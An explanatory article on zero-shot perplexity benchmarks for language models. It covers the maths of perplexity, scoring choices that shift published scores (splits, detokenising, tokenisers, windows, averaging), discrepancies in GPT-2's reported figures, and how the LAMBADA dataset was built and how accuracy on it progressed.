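# Zero-shot perplexity benchmarks for language models: what LAMBADA, Penn Treebank, WikiText, AG News, PubMed and arXiv measure, and where they mislead

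## What perplexity is and how these corpora became a standard test

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model, today almost always a neural network, assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities it assigns to a real passage as a single number, and a lower number means better prediction. Researchers who propose a new kind of model often train it on one large body of web pages and then report its perplexity on a fixed group of other corpora: LAMBADA (narrative passages), Penn Treebank (Wall Street Journal articles), WikiText (Wikipedia), the One Billion Word corpus (news sentences), AG News (short news items), and scientific papers from PubMed and arXiv.

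Only some of these corpora were built to measure language models. AG News is a topic-classification set, the PubMed and arXiv papers come from work on automatic summarisation, and linguists annotated Penn Treebank by hand with parts of speech and sentence structure. Researchers now report scores on these corpora side by side and infer abilities from them, such as a grasp of syntax or knowledge of the world. How far the scores support such inferences depends largely on what perplexity measures.

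### From probabilities to one number

The unit of prediction is the token, usually a word or a piece of a word. Most of the studies discussed here borrow the tokeniser of GPT-2, a 2019 model from the company OpenAI, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text the model spreads a total probability of 1 over the whole vocabulary, and the scorer looks up how much of it went to the token that the human writer actually put there. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the text. For a text of any length that product is vanishingly small, so in practice one adds logarithms instead, and the sum is the log-likelihood:

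$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, N, and reversing the sign gives the average cost per token, known as the cross-entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, whose natural logarithm is −4.16. Dividing by −3 gives 1.386, and exp(1.386) gives a perplexity of 4. Choosing at random among four equally likely tokens at each step would give the same score. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1, and one that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would score 50,257.

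Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, so the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 is also 4. This makes it sensitive to tokens that the model considers very unlikely. If the last probability falls from 1/8 to 1/1000, perplexity rises from 4 to 20, even though the other two probabilities haven't changed. In a real corpus, these tokens can be rare names, symbols, or leftovers of old formatting that no ordinary web page contains.

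Taking the exponential also makes the same difference in loss look larger at higher perplexities. In a tuning experiment, *Anchored Diffusion Language Model* (Rout, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2025) reports a loss of 3.1055 per token for the best setting (perplexity 22.32) and 3.1663 for a weaker one (perplexity 23.72). The difference of 0.06 in loss becomes 1.4 in perplexity, and near a perplexity of 100 it would be about six points. It is safer to compare perplexities as ratios ("6 per cent lower") than as differences.

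Texts themselves differ in how predictable they are. Over a whole source of text q, the cross-entropy of a model p splits into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here H(q), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the source, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D is the amount the model's errors add to it. No model can remove the entropy, and nobody knows exactly how large it is for news or biomedical papers. So a score of 26 on WikiText and 82 on Penn Treebank does not show that a model handles encyclopaedia articles three times as well as newspaper ones. Comparing scores makes sense only between models on the same corpus.

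### What "zero-shot" means here

The older method was to train a model on the training portion of such a corpus and score it on the rest. In the zero-shot version, the model is not trained or tuned on that portion. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a test of generalisation. The paper measures how well models trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, predict datasets they have not seen. Elsewhere in the field, "zero-shot" usually means giving a model a task without worked examples, but here the model gets no task or prompt and only assigns probabilities to existing text.

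Perplexity rises sharply when a model is tested on corpora it wasn't trained on. The ordinary left-to-right baseline of Sahoo and colleagues scores 17.54 on OpenWebText documents held out from training. On the seven outside corpora, a baseline with twice the training scores between 25.75 (WikiText) and 82.05 (Penn Treebank). Part of that rise is due to unfamiliarity, and part may be because the texts are harder for any model to predict. The same group also trained a left-to-right model directly on one of these corpora, One Billion Word, and it scored 22.32, against 51.25 zero-shot. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the model trained on the corpus also used a different tokeniser, which ignores capital letters, and saw 128 tokens at a time instead of 1,024.

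"Zero-shot" describes a training procedure and doesn't guarantee that the model has never seen the benchmark text. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, and those pages could include some of the benchmark text or a near copy of it.

### Two kinds of model in the same table

An autoregressive model such as GPT-2 predicts a text from left to right, one token at a time, and bases each prediction on everything before it. The formula for perplexity fits such a model exactly, because the probabilities in the sum are the ones the model produces.

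A masked diffusion model is trained to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, has been blanked out. It generates text by starting from a fully blank sequence and filling it in over several steps, often many positions at a time. Because it has no single left-to-right series of predictions whose log-probabilities can be added up, its published perplexities are upper bounds, which some tables mark with "≤".

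The second design is attractive for its speed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* that an autoregressive model needs more steps as the text gets longer, while a masked diffusion model can fill many blanks in one step. They also explain that samplers usually choose the tokens within a step independently of each other, so the result can be plausible at every position but inconsistent as a whole.

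### How the set came together

The core of this set goes back to OpenAI's 2019 evaluation of GPT-2, which scored the model on existing language benchmarks without further training. Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, identify five of these as the ones that measured perplexity: LAMBADA, WikiText2, Penn Treebank, WikiText103 and One Billion Word. They reused all five to compare their diffusion model, SEDD, with a well-known autoregressive model. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so Lou et al. trained on OpenWebText instead, which they describe as typical practice that does not meaningfully affect results.

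Lou and colleagues' main claim was that SEDD beat GPT-2 on a majority of the tests, which at the smaller of two model sizes means three out of five. SEDD won clearly on Penn Treebank (at most 114.24 against 138.43) and by less than a point on each of the two WikiText sets, which are a small and a large edition of one corpus. It lost on LAMBADA (50.92 against 45.04) and on One Billion Word (79.29 against 75.20). If the two WikiText sets are counted as one, SEDD won two and lost two. The One Billion Word comparison is also less reliable than the others, because it is the only one for which Lou and colleagues did not recompute GPT-2's score under their own conditions; the public code behaved unexpectedly on that corpus. The SEDD figures are upper bounds, so its true perplexities could be somewhat lower, and therefore better, than the table shows. The result was still notable for a kind of model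 that had been far behind.

A year later Sahoo and colleagues created the current set by keeping a single WikiText entry and adding AG News and the PubMed and arXiv papers. They scored every dataset on its validation split. Their masked diffusion model, MDLM, had lower perplexity than the autoregressive baseline on LAMBADA (47.52 against 51.28), PubMed (41.89 against 49.01) and arXiv (37.37 against 41.73), and higher perplexity on the other four. It was 13 points higher on Penn Treebank and 7 points higher on WikiText, but the WikiText gap is larger in proportion, at 27 per cent against 16.

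Two of the three wins came on corpora that were new to the set. Sahoo and colleagues hypothesize that LAMBADA and the scientific papers differ more from OpenWebText, and that learning to fill in blanks may make a model more robust on unfamiliar text. By then, GPT-2's old tests were also being used to gauge how well a model handles text unlike its training data.

Papers regularly reported the seven-corpus row in 2025. Rout and colleagues report it for a diffusion model that predicts the important words of a passage first, and their autoregressive row repeats the 2024 row to the second decimal. In *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compress a slow diffusion model into a fast one and use the seven scores to check that the compression has not damaged the model's general language ability.

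Copying results from paper to paper can mix different models in one row. In Zheng and colleagues' table, the row labelled GPT2 uses Lou and colleagues' GPT-2 figures for WikiText and LAMBADA, but the other five figures match a different model, Sahoo and colleagues' retrained baseline. The choice of baseline matters for at least one conclusion. Zheng and colleagues point out that the compressed model beats GPT-2 on WikiText, with a perplexity of 35.20 against 41.60, but the retrained baseline scores 25.75, much better than either. Differences in training data, or in how each group prepared and split the text, could explain a gap that large between GPT-2 and the retrained baseline.

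Nearly all of this work uses small models. The models in Zheng and colleagues' table have about 170 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, while the LLaDA series includes masked diffusion models with up to 8 billion. Small models suit this kind of test because it is practical for a research group to retrain the competing models on the same data with the same tokeniser. Differences in perplexity are hard to interpret otherwise.

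Perplexity is still a point of reference in 2026, but papers on larger models rely on it less as evidence. In *Dynamic Chunking for Diffusion Language Models*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) credit an earlier design with the best perplexity among discrete diffusion models. They support their own design, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with results on reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. Hu and colleagues prioritize text quality and generation speed.

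### What each corpus is supposed to test

Two of the 2025 papers describe the corpora one by one, so the original purpose of each can be compared with the ability authors now say it tests. The years are the publication dates of the sources Rout and colleagues cite for each corpus.

| Corpus | Year | Kind of text | Original purpose | Ability tested, according to Rout and colleagues | Ability tested, according to Zheng and colleagues |
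|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2016 | Short narrative passages | Predicting a missing last word from the whole passage | Understanding context beyond the last sentence | Understanding long-range dependencies |
| Penn Treebank | 1993 | Wall Street Journal articles | Hand-annotated grammar for linguistics and parsing | Syntactic fluency and local coherence | None named |
| WikiText | 2017 | Long Wikipedia articles | Language modelling | Factual correctness and world knowledge | None named |
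| One Billion Word | 2013 | News from a web crawl | Language modelling | None named | None named |
| AG News | 2015 | News items in four categories | Topic classification | Predicting the topic label | None named; raw text only |
| PubMed | 2018 | Biomedical papers | Summarisation | Scientific language | Specialised biomedical text |
| arXiv | 2018 | Scientific preprints | Summarisation | Scientific language | Specialised, formal text |

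The two papers agree on LAMBADA and, more loosely, on the scientific papers. Elsewhere, Zheng and colleagues are more cautious. Rout and colleagues treat Penn Treebank as a test of syntax and WikiText as a test of factual knowledge, while Zheng and colleagues describe them only as a set of newspaper articles and a standard corpus of long articles. Perplexity doesn't measure syntax or factual knowledge separately, because a badly predicted comma and a badly predicted date enter the average in the same way.

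The disagreement over AG News is about what the test consists of. The corpus was made for predicting topic labels, but the number in the table is the perplexity of the news text, which is computed without labels. Zheng and colleagues state this explicitly.

The two descriptions of PubMed differ on what text it contains. Rout and colleagues describe pairs of a document body and a summary, usually drawn from the abstract or conclusion, while Zheng and colleagues say the dataset consists of abstracts. Abstracts are short and dense and follow a fairly fixed pattern, whereas the body of a paper gives a model far more preceding text, so perplexity on one doesn't indicate perplexity on the other.

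## How a corpus is turned into a score

GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's four GPT-2 models, has at least three published perplexities on Penn Treebank. OpenAI reported about 66 in 2019. Lou and colleagues recomputed the score and got 138.43, and *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* (Deschenaux and Gulcehre, 2024) reports 129.98. All three groups scored the same trained model on the same corpus, but they computed the score differently. Computing it involves choosing a portion of the corpus, cleaning the text, splitting it into tokens, cutting it to fit the model's context window and averaging the result. Some of these choices change a score by more than the differences between models that papers report as findings.

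### Choosing a split and cleaning the text

Corpora usually have separate training, validation and test portions, and a zero-shot score can come from any of them. Lou and colleagues scored the test portions, except for WikiText-2, where they used the training portion because WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share a test set. All eight models in their table score between 1 and 6 per cent worse on that training portion than on the shared test set. Sahoo and colleagues used validation portions, as did Deschenaux, Gulcehre and Sahoo (2026) in *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II*. Changing the split doesn't systematically raise or lower scores, because it only swaps one sample of text for another. A difference of a few per cent can still matter, because at the smaller model size SEDD beat GPT-2 on the two WikiText entries by 1.4 and 2.4 per cent.

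The next step is to undo the corpus's old formatting. The makers of several of these corpora worked when language models counted whole words, and they put spaces around punctuation and split contractions. A sentence may read "the company does n't expect a profit , he said". GPT-2 learned from web pages, where a space before a comma is rare, so it gives this formatting a low probability. A detokeniser turns the sentence back into "the company doesn't expect a profit, he said".

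Cleaning changes the number of tokens as well as their probabilities. GPT-2's tokeniser makes three tokens of "does n't" and two of "doesn't". The model gives the extra token a low probability the first time it appears, but after a page of such text it may have picked up the pattern and predict the token with near certainty. Leaving some of these artefacts in the text can therefore lower the average loss per token in a long window. Overall, though, cleaning helps a model trained on web text. OpenAI reported in 2019 that its detokenisers improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

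A detokeniser should also be invertible, meaning that the original file can be rebuilt exactly from the cleaned one. The probability of the cleaned text is then also a valid probability for the original. If the script discards information, for instance by merging two kinds of quotation mark, the model no longer has to predict which kind came next, and it is scored on an easier text. No script can restore words that the corpus's makers replaced with an unknown-word marker. Deschenaux and colleagues follow Lou and colleagues' detokenising procedure, so the scores in that line of papers share at least this step.

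### Tokens, words and bytes

The tokeniser determines how many predictions the model makes for a given text, and therefore what the average is an average of. The total log-likelihood of the text doesn't depend on how one counts its length. Write ℓ for that total, in natural logarithms, and let the text have N tokens, W words and B bytes. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text; an ordinary English letter takes one.) Token perplexity and word perplexity are then

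$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{token}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell}{N}\right), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{word}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell}{W}\right)$$

Since ℓ/W equals ℓ/N multiplied by N/W, one converts into the other by a power:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{word}} = \left(\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{token}}\right)^{N/W}$$

For bits per byte, one divides by the number of bytes and uses logarithms to base 2:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\ell}{B \ln 2} = \log_2\left(\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{token}}\right) \times \frac{N}{B}$$

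If a model has a token perplexity of 25 on a text with 1.3 tokens per word and 4.5 bytes per token, its word perplexity is 25 to the power 1.3, or about 66. The same predictions give 1.03 bits per byte, which is the base-2 logarithm of 25 (4.64) divided by 4.5.

Suppose a second model gives the same total probability to the same text, but its tokeniser cuts words more finely, into 1.5 tokens each. Its token perplexity is only 16.3, a third lower than the first model's, because the same total log loss is spread over more tokens. Its word perplexity is still 66 and its bits per byte still 1.03, so it has predicted the text no better. A finer tokeniser lowers token perplexity whenever the total likelihood stays the same, which is why research groups that compare small models usually retrain all of them with the GPT-2 tokeniser.

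*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) reports WikiText perplexities of 7.94 for Llama 3, an autoregressive model, and 14.50 for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. Both models have 8 billion parameters, but the paper cautions that they differ in training data and computing power. They also have different tokenisers, so the two figures are not in quite the same unit. Under the conversion formula, the two scores would represent equally good predictions only if Llama 3's tokeniser produced 29 per cent more tokens than LLaDA's from the same text. That is implausible for two vocabularies of similar size, so most of the gap must have another cause.

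The unit also affects how large a difference looks. On text8, a corpus that models predict one character at a time, Lou and colleagues report 1.23 bits per character for an autoregressive model and at most 1.39 for SEDD, a gap of 13 per cent. At six characters per word, counting the space, these figures correspond to word perplexities of about 167 and 324, the second almost twice the first. Even ratios between perplexities depend on the unit. At 1.3 tokens per word, a model that is 6 per cent better per token is nearly 8 per cent better per word.

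Word perplexity also depends on what counts as a word. In the old format, a comma is a word and "does n't" is two. Suppose a text has 100 such units but only 85 words in the everyday sense. A perplexity of 66 over the 100 units becomes about 138 over the 85 words, even though the model and the text are the same. For WikiText, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program that many groups use to run benchmarks, counts words and bytes in the original file, before detokenising, so a different detokeniser can't change the divisor. The program reports word perplexity, byte perplexity and bits per byte.

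Bits per byte is the better choice for comparing models with different tokenisers, but it doesn't correct for every difference between them. The tokeniser that several groups use for models trained on One Billion Word ignores capital letters. A model that never has to predict capitals has a slightly easier text to predict, and dividing by the bytes of the full text makes it look better than it is. A small bias in the other direction arises because most strings can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the usual procedure counts only the sequence that the tokeniser produces. The model's true probability for the string is the sum of the probabilities of all the possible sequences, so the reported bits per byte are slightly too high.

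### Joining documents and cutting windows

GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, and most of the small models in this literature have the same limit. Corpora are far longer, and their documents range from single sentences in One Billion Word to whole research papers. Researchers in this area usually join all the documents into one stream and cut it into windows of equal length, rather than scoring each document separately. Turok et al. and Deschenaux et al. both do this for the entire validation or test split.

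Joining documents has two opposing effects on perplexity. A short news item now follows other news items, which give the model examples of the kind of text and formatting to expect, and this tends to lower perplexity. But the item just before it is usually about something else, so the model has to predict the opening words from irrelevant context, which tends to raise perplexity. An end-of-text marker, a special token between documents, would at least mark where a new document starts.

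Deschenaux and colleagues put such a marker between documents when they trained on OpenWebText but leave it out when they score the seven corpora. The models are therefore scored on changes of subject without the marker that accompanied them in training. The effect on perplexity depends on how often a new document begins. Suppose the missing marker adds 6 nats (units of natural logarithm) to the opening words of each document. If the documents are 50 tokens long, that is 0.12 nats per token, and perplexity rises by 13 per cent. If they are 5,000 tokens long, it rises by about 0.1 per cent. The figure of 6 nats is only an illustration, but leaving out markers should raise perplexity much more on AG News and One Billion Word than on full scientific papers. This may explain part of the difference between a model's scores on news and on papers.

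Markers in the training data seem to matter less. Sahoo and colleagues trained their autoregressive baseline on windows that began and ended with a special token. The autoregressive model in Turok and colleagues' table has the same design and training text, but its training windows had no such tokens. The two models' perplexities are within 2 per cent of each other on all seven corpora. For example, the model trained without the tokens has a lower perplexity on Penn Treebank (81.07 against 82.05) but a higher one on LAMBADA (52.13 against 51.28). Differences of that size could come from ordinary variation between training runs. Neither group put markers between documents at test time, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of omitting them from the test data.

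Cutting the stream into separate windows makes the tokens at the start of each window harder to predict, because the model can't see the text before the cut. It predicts the first token with no context and the tenth from only nine tokens. Suppose, again with invented losses, that the average is 4.0 nats over the first 100 tokens of a window and 3.3 after that. With 128-token windows, the usual length for models trained on One Billion Word, perplexity would be 46.8. It would be 29.0 with 1,024 tokens and 28.1 with 2,048, the length Turok and colleagues use for LLaDA. A longer context window will generally lower perplexity on continuous prose, even for a model that is no better at predicting the next word from a given context.

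A sliding window removes most of this disadvantage. The scorer feeds the model 1,024 tokens but counts only the last 512, then moves forward 512 tokens and repeats. After the first window, every counted token has at least 512 tokens of context. In the example above, perplexity drops from 29.0 to about 27.1. This takes twice as much computation as separate windows, and smaller steps take even more. Moving one token at a time gives every prediction the fullest context but requires about a thousand times as many runs of the model as separate windows.

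Lou and colleagues scored both GPT-2 and SEDD without a sliding window, and they note that this makes GPT-2's perplexities higher than the ones OpenAI published. This is a reasonable way to compare the two models, because SEDD's score is a bound on the probability of a whole window, and comparing it with a GPT-2 score in which every token has a long preceding context would be unfair. However, their GPT-2 figures understate how well GPT-2 predicts text when its context window is full.

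### Averaging

Once every window has a loss, there are two ways to combine the losses into a single perplexity. The standard way is to average the losses and then take the exponential, which matches the definition of perplexity. Turok and colleagues and Deschenaux and Gulcehre all do this. The other way is to turn each window's loss into a perplexity and average the perplexities. Lou and colleagues did this, according to Deschenaux and Gulcehre.

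With two windows whose average losses are 3 and 4 nats, the standard order gives exp(3.5), or 33.1. The reverse order averages 20.1 and 54.6 and gives 37.3. The exponential curve bends upwards, so averaging after exponentiating can never give the lower result, and the two agree only if every window has the same loss. The gap grows with the spread of the losses. If they follow a bell curve with variance σ², the reverse order inflates the score by a factor of

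$$\exp\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

A few badly predicted windows, such as a table of share prices in a newspaper corpus, can greatly raise the reverse-order score. This score also gives a 20-token document as much weight as a 1,000-token one unless the scorer has cut the text into equal pieces.

### The published scores of GPT-2 small

The table gives the perplexities of GPT-2 small on the five corpora that Lou and colleagues adopted from OpenAI. OpenAI's LAMBADA score covers only the last word of each passage, so it is missing here.

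| Corpus | OpenAI, 2019 | Lou and colleagues | Deschenaux and Gulcehre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | about 66 | 138.43 | 129.98 |
| WikiText-2 | about 29 | 42.43 (training portion) | 39.58 |
| WikiText-103 | about 37.5 | 41.60 | 39.58 |
| One Billion Word | 75.20 | 75.20 (not recomputed) | 52.81 |
| LAMBADA | – | 45.04 | 44.66 |

Deschenaux and Gulcehre attribute the differences between the last two columns to the order of averaging. This is plausible for Penn Treebank and WikiText. Their scores are lower, as they would have to be under this explanation, and by the formula above, a standard deviation between windows of about 0.36 nats would account for the whole gap on Penn Treebank, and 0.32 nats for the gap on WikiText-103. Windows of real text can easily vary that much. The WikiText-2 figures can't be compared fairly, because Lou and colleagues scored a different portion of the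 corpus.

This explanation can't be complete, however, because the reverse order should give the higher number, and for GPT-2 medium, the next size up, it gives the lower one. Lou and colleagues report 35.66 on LAMBADA, and Deschenaux and Gulcehre report 35.88. GPT-2's likelihood involves no random sampling, so chance can't explain the difference. The two groups must also have differed in something else, perhaps in how they cut the passages into windows or weighted them.

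Small discrepancies mean less for SEDD, because its score is a random estimate of a bound. Deschenaux and Gulcehre's table shows how noisy that estimate is. GPT-2 has a perplexity of 39.576 on both WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which indicates that they scored the same text under both names. SEDD's two scores on that text differ by 0.1 per cent at the small size and 1.1 per cent at the medium size.

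The gap between OpenAI's figures and the later ones is harder to explain. Lou and colleagues mention only the sliding window. At face value, Deschenaux and Gulcehre's published scores, which use the standard order of averaging, imply a loss higher than OpenAI's by 0.05 nats on WikiText-103 and 0.68 on Penn Treebank. It is hard to see why the same change of window would raise the loss over ten times as much on one corpus as on the other. The unit doesn't explain the gap either, because OpenAI divided by the number of words, and converting its scores into token perplexities would lower them further. At 1.3 tokens per word, a word perplexity of 66 becomes a token perplexity of about 25.

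The most likely remaining cause is how the text was prepared, although neither later paper tests this. In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-2 small scores about 29 on one edition of WikiText and 37.5 on the other, even though both editions use the same test articles. The editions differ in how many rare words their makers replaced with an unknown-word marker, so preparing the same articles differently may change the score by about eight points.

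Another oddity in Deschenaux and Gulcehre's results supports the same conclusion. On Penn Treebank, GPT-2 large scores 139.43, worse than the medium (116.52) and small (129.98) models. On LAMBADA and WikiText the three models improve steadily with size, as they also did on Penn Treebank in OpenAI's evaluation. A larger model of the same family should predict newspaper prose better, so this Penn Treebank score probably depends heavily on a few kinds of token that have little to do with such prose, such as markers and leftover formatting.

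On One Billion Word, Lou and colleagues kept OpenAI's score of 75.20 for GPT-2 small, while Deschenaux and Gulcehre recomputed it and got 52.81. A change of unit from words to tokens can't explain the whole gap. The number of tokens per word is a property of the text, so it must be the same for every size of GPT-2. But under the conversion formula, the small model's two scores imply 1.089 tokens per word, while the medium model's scores, 55.72 and 43.63, imply 1.065. At 1.065 tokens per word, the small model's word perplexity would be 68, not 75.

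These discrepancies have a limited effect on a comparison as long as every model in it is scored by the same procedure. On Penn Treebank, SEDD beats GPT-2 small by 17 per cent in Lou and colleagues' version and by 15 per cent in Deschenaux and Gulcehre's. Compared with OpenAI's score of 66 for GPT-2 small, SEDD's 114.24 would instead look 73 per cent worse. A similar mismatch did occur on One Billion Word, because the GPT-2 score was borrowed. Deschenaux and Gulcehre write that their recalculation leaves the conclusions unchanged, and SEDD does still win and lose on the same corpora. But its deficit on One Billion Word grows from 5 per cent to 49 per cent when the borrowed score is replaced with the recomputed one.

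## LAMBADA: predicting a last word that needs the whole passage

Each item in LAMBADA is a short extract from a novel, and the task is to predict its last word. People can guess the word after reading the whole extract but not after reading only the final sentence. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues built the dataset because a language model can write sensible sentences without keeping track of what came before them. Their paper, *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), cites a chatbot that said it was a lawyer and, one question later, a doctor. Papers on diffusion models report perplexity over every word of the extract, so the last word has very little influence on the score, yet they still describe LAMBADA as a test of whether a model keeps track of earlier text.

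### Choosing the passages

The extracts come from BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. Paperno and colleagues chose these over news or famous books because general knowledge would be of little help. After removing duplicates and offensive material, they had 5,325 novels with 465 million words. Half of the novels became training text and the test passages came from the other half, so the training text contains no other part of the test novels. Models trained on other collections lack this safeguard, because those collections may include the same novels.

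A passage consists of a final sentence plus the smallest number of whole sentences before it that adds up to at least 50 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). The first filter was automatic. Four simple language models scored each passage, and a passage dropped out if any of them gave its last word a probability of 0.00175 or more, which is about 1 in 570. More than 200,000 of the remaining passages then went to paid crowd workers, in three rounds:

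1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word.
2. If that guess was exactly right, a second person did the same.
3. If the second guess was right too, other people saw only the final sentence. The passage entered the corpus only if none of ten people found the word, with three guesses each.

The first round eliminated 84 to 86 per cent of the passages, the second another 6 to 7 per cent and the third 3 to 5 per cent. About one in 25 survived, at an average cost of $1.24. That left 10,022 passages, averaging 75 tokens each, with 4,869 in the development set and 5,153 in the test set.

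In one passage, a woman tells a man she had thought she was going to lose the baby. He says he was scared too. She is surprised, and when he asks why, she says the baby wasn't exactly planned. The final sentence is "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a", with "miscarriage" as the missing word. From that sentence alone, the word could be "dog", "drink" or many other nouns. A reader of the whole passage can infer that the man takes her last remark as an accusation and is rejecting it. "Abortion" would also suit the topic, but it would need "an" before it.

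### What readers could guess

Most LAMBADA passages are easier than this one in one respect, because the target word appears earlier in the passage. Paperno and colleagues found that this was true of more than 80 per cent of LAMBADA passages, but of less than 15 per cent of the passages they gave to the crowd workers. The human rounds therefore produced the difference. People can rarely guess the exact word an author used unless they have just read it, and the rules accepted no synonyms, so a reader who guessed "baby" where the author had written "child" would have eliminated the passage.

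Proper nouns make up 48 per cent of the target words, common nouns 37 per cent and verbs only 7.7 per cent. Every proper noun also appears earlier in its passage, which makes sense, since no reader could guess the name of a character who hadn't been mentioned. For example, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery are talking about a craftsman in one passage that ends with "And Polish, to boot," said ____. The missing word is Gabriel. Heather and Flannery have just spoken, so it is probably his turn. Working that out takes some grasp of how conversations go, but the passage names the only three plausible answers.

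About 16 per cent of the passages don't contain the target word in any form. Some contain a related word, such as "death" when the answer is "died". Others depend on knowledge of everyday life. In one, the narrator sits under a tree with toast, fruit and cold water, and the last sentence says this almost made up for the lack of coffee. These passages come closest to testing broad understanding, but they are a small part of the corpus.

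When Paperno and colleagues tested a program that picked a random capitalised word from the passage, it was right only 7.3 per cent of the time. But a general preference for repeated words helps a lot. They tested an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences, with and without a cache that raises the probability of words already in the passage. The cache cut the model's perplexity on the last word from 3,125 to 768. On a control set of 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels, it cut perplexity only from 285 to 270.

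*Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) reports a similar result for a neural network. Adding a cache greatly improved the LAMBADA score, but the best weight for the cache was different on the control set. The paper attributes this difference to repetition, since the target word appears earlier in the passage in 83 per cent of the development set and 14 per cent of the control set. A model can therefore score better on LAMBADA by giving repeated words a higher probability than ordinary fiction justifies.

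The distances involved are also short. LAMBADA tests whether a model can connect the end of a passage to something a few sentences earlier, very often a name. The readers saw at least 50 tokens of context, but nobody measured how much of it they needed. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 nevertheless describes LAMBADA as a test of long-range dependencies in which people need at least 50 tokens. The procedure shows only that the final sentence was not enough. In the conversation about the craftsman, the three or four lines just before the final sentence are sufficient. A whole passage takes up about 7 per cent of a 1,024-token context window, and experiments on how far back models use context need longer texts, such as WikiText.

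### Accuracy from 2016 to GPT-3

Paperno and colleagues intended accuracy, the share of passages in which the model's first choice is the right word, to be the main measure. They argued that readers had shown these words to be predictable, so a good model should be able to name them, not merely give them a fairly high probability. They also reported perplexity because accuracy was too low to separate the models, none of which got more than 0.1 per cent right. An LSTM, the standard neural network for language at the time, got none right and had a last-word perplexity of 5,357, although it got 21.9 per cent right on the control set.

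The design of the corpus made some of this failure inevitable, as Paperno and colleagues acknowledge. Passages were kept only if all four filtering models gave the last word a probability below 0.00175, so each of those models must have a perplexity above 1/0.00175, or 571, on the last words. The models in the experiment were different but mostly of similar kinds, so scores in the hundreds or thousands were to be expected.

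Later work made the task easier by limiting the possible answers. *Universal Transformers* (2018) tested its model in two settings. In the language modelling setting, the model can answer with any word in its vocabulary. In the reading comprehension setting, it chooses among the words of the passage. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) explains that in this second setting the model gives each word in the context a probability of being the answer, adds together the probabilities for each repeated word, and picks the word with the highest total. The context contains only a few dozen candidates, and the answer is among them more than 80 per cent of the time. The Universal Transformer's accuracy was about 19 per cent in language modelling and 56.25 per cent in reading comprehension.

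OpenAI returned to the open vocabulary with GPT-2, whose largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted the last word correctly 52.66 per cent of the time. Most of its wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. After "said", for example, "the" is reasonable because "the old man" may follow. The input to a left-to-right model doesn't indicate that the next word is the last one. When OpenAI excluded common function words as answers, accuracy rose to 63.24 per cent without any change to the model.

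With GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, OpenAI addressed the same problem through the prompt. Given only the passage, GPT-3 predicted the last word correctly 76.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.4 per cent when OpenAI presented the task as filling in a blank and put several solved examples before it, which showed the model that the answer should be a single closing word. With only one solved example, accuracy was 72.5 per cent, lower than with none. For the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, using several examples reduced accuracy by almost 20 points. A change of format can therefore affect accuracy as much as a large increase in model size, and can help one model while harming another.

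| Model | Year | Conditions | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity of the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2016 | Open vocabulary | 0 | 5,357 |
| N-gram model with cache | 2016 | Open vocabulary | 0.1 | 768 |
| Universal Transformer | 2018 | Open vocabulary | about 19 | – |
| Universal Transformer | 2018 | Words from the passage only | 56.25 | – |
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | OpenAI's text | 45.99 | 35.13 |
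| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2019 | OpenAI's text, function words barred for accuracy | 63.24 | 8.63 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2020 | OpenAI's text, no examples | 76.2 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2020 | OpenAI's text, several examples | 86.4 | 1.92 |

GPT-3's best result is about as good as human performance, which *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* gives as 86 per cent, based on a 2017 estimate. People miss about one in seven of these words, even though two readers guessed each one correctly when the dataset was built, because some of those readers guessed by luck and a third reader won't always do the same.

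The result also shows that GPT-3 did more than copy. By OpenAI's count, 19 per cent of the answers don't occur in the passage, so a model that only copied words from the passage would score at most 81 per cent. GPT-3 must have supplied some of the missing words, whether by understanding the passage or by recalling it from its training data, where OpenAI found many of the test passages.

### Two versions of the text

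Two versions of LAMBADA go by the same name. The official release is in lower case and separates punctuation from words. OpenAI used a copy without this processing for GPT-2 and again for GPT-3, and many later groups adopted that copy.

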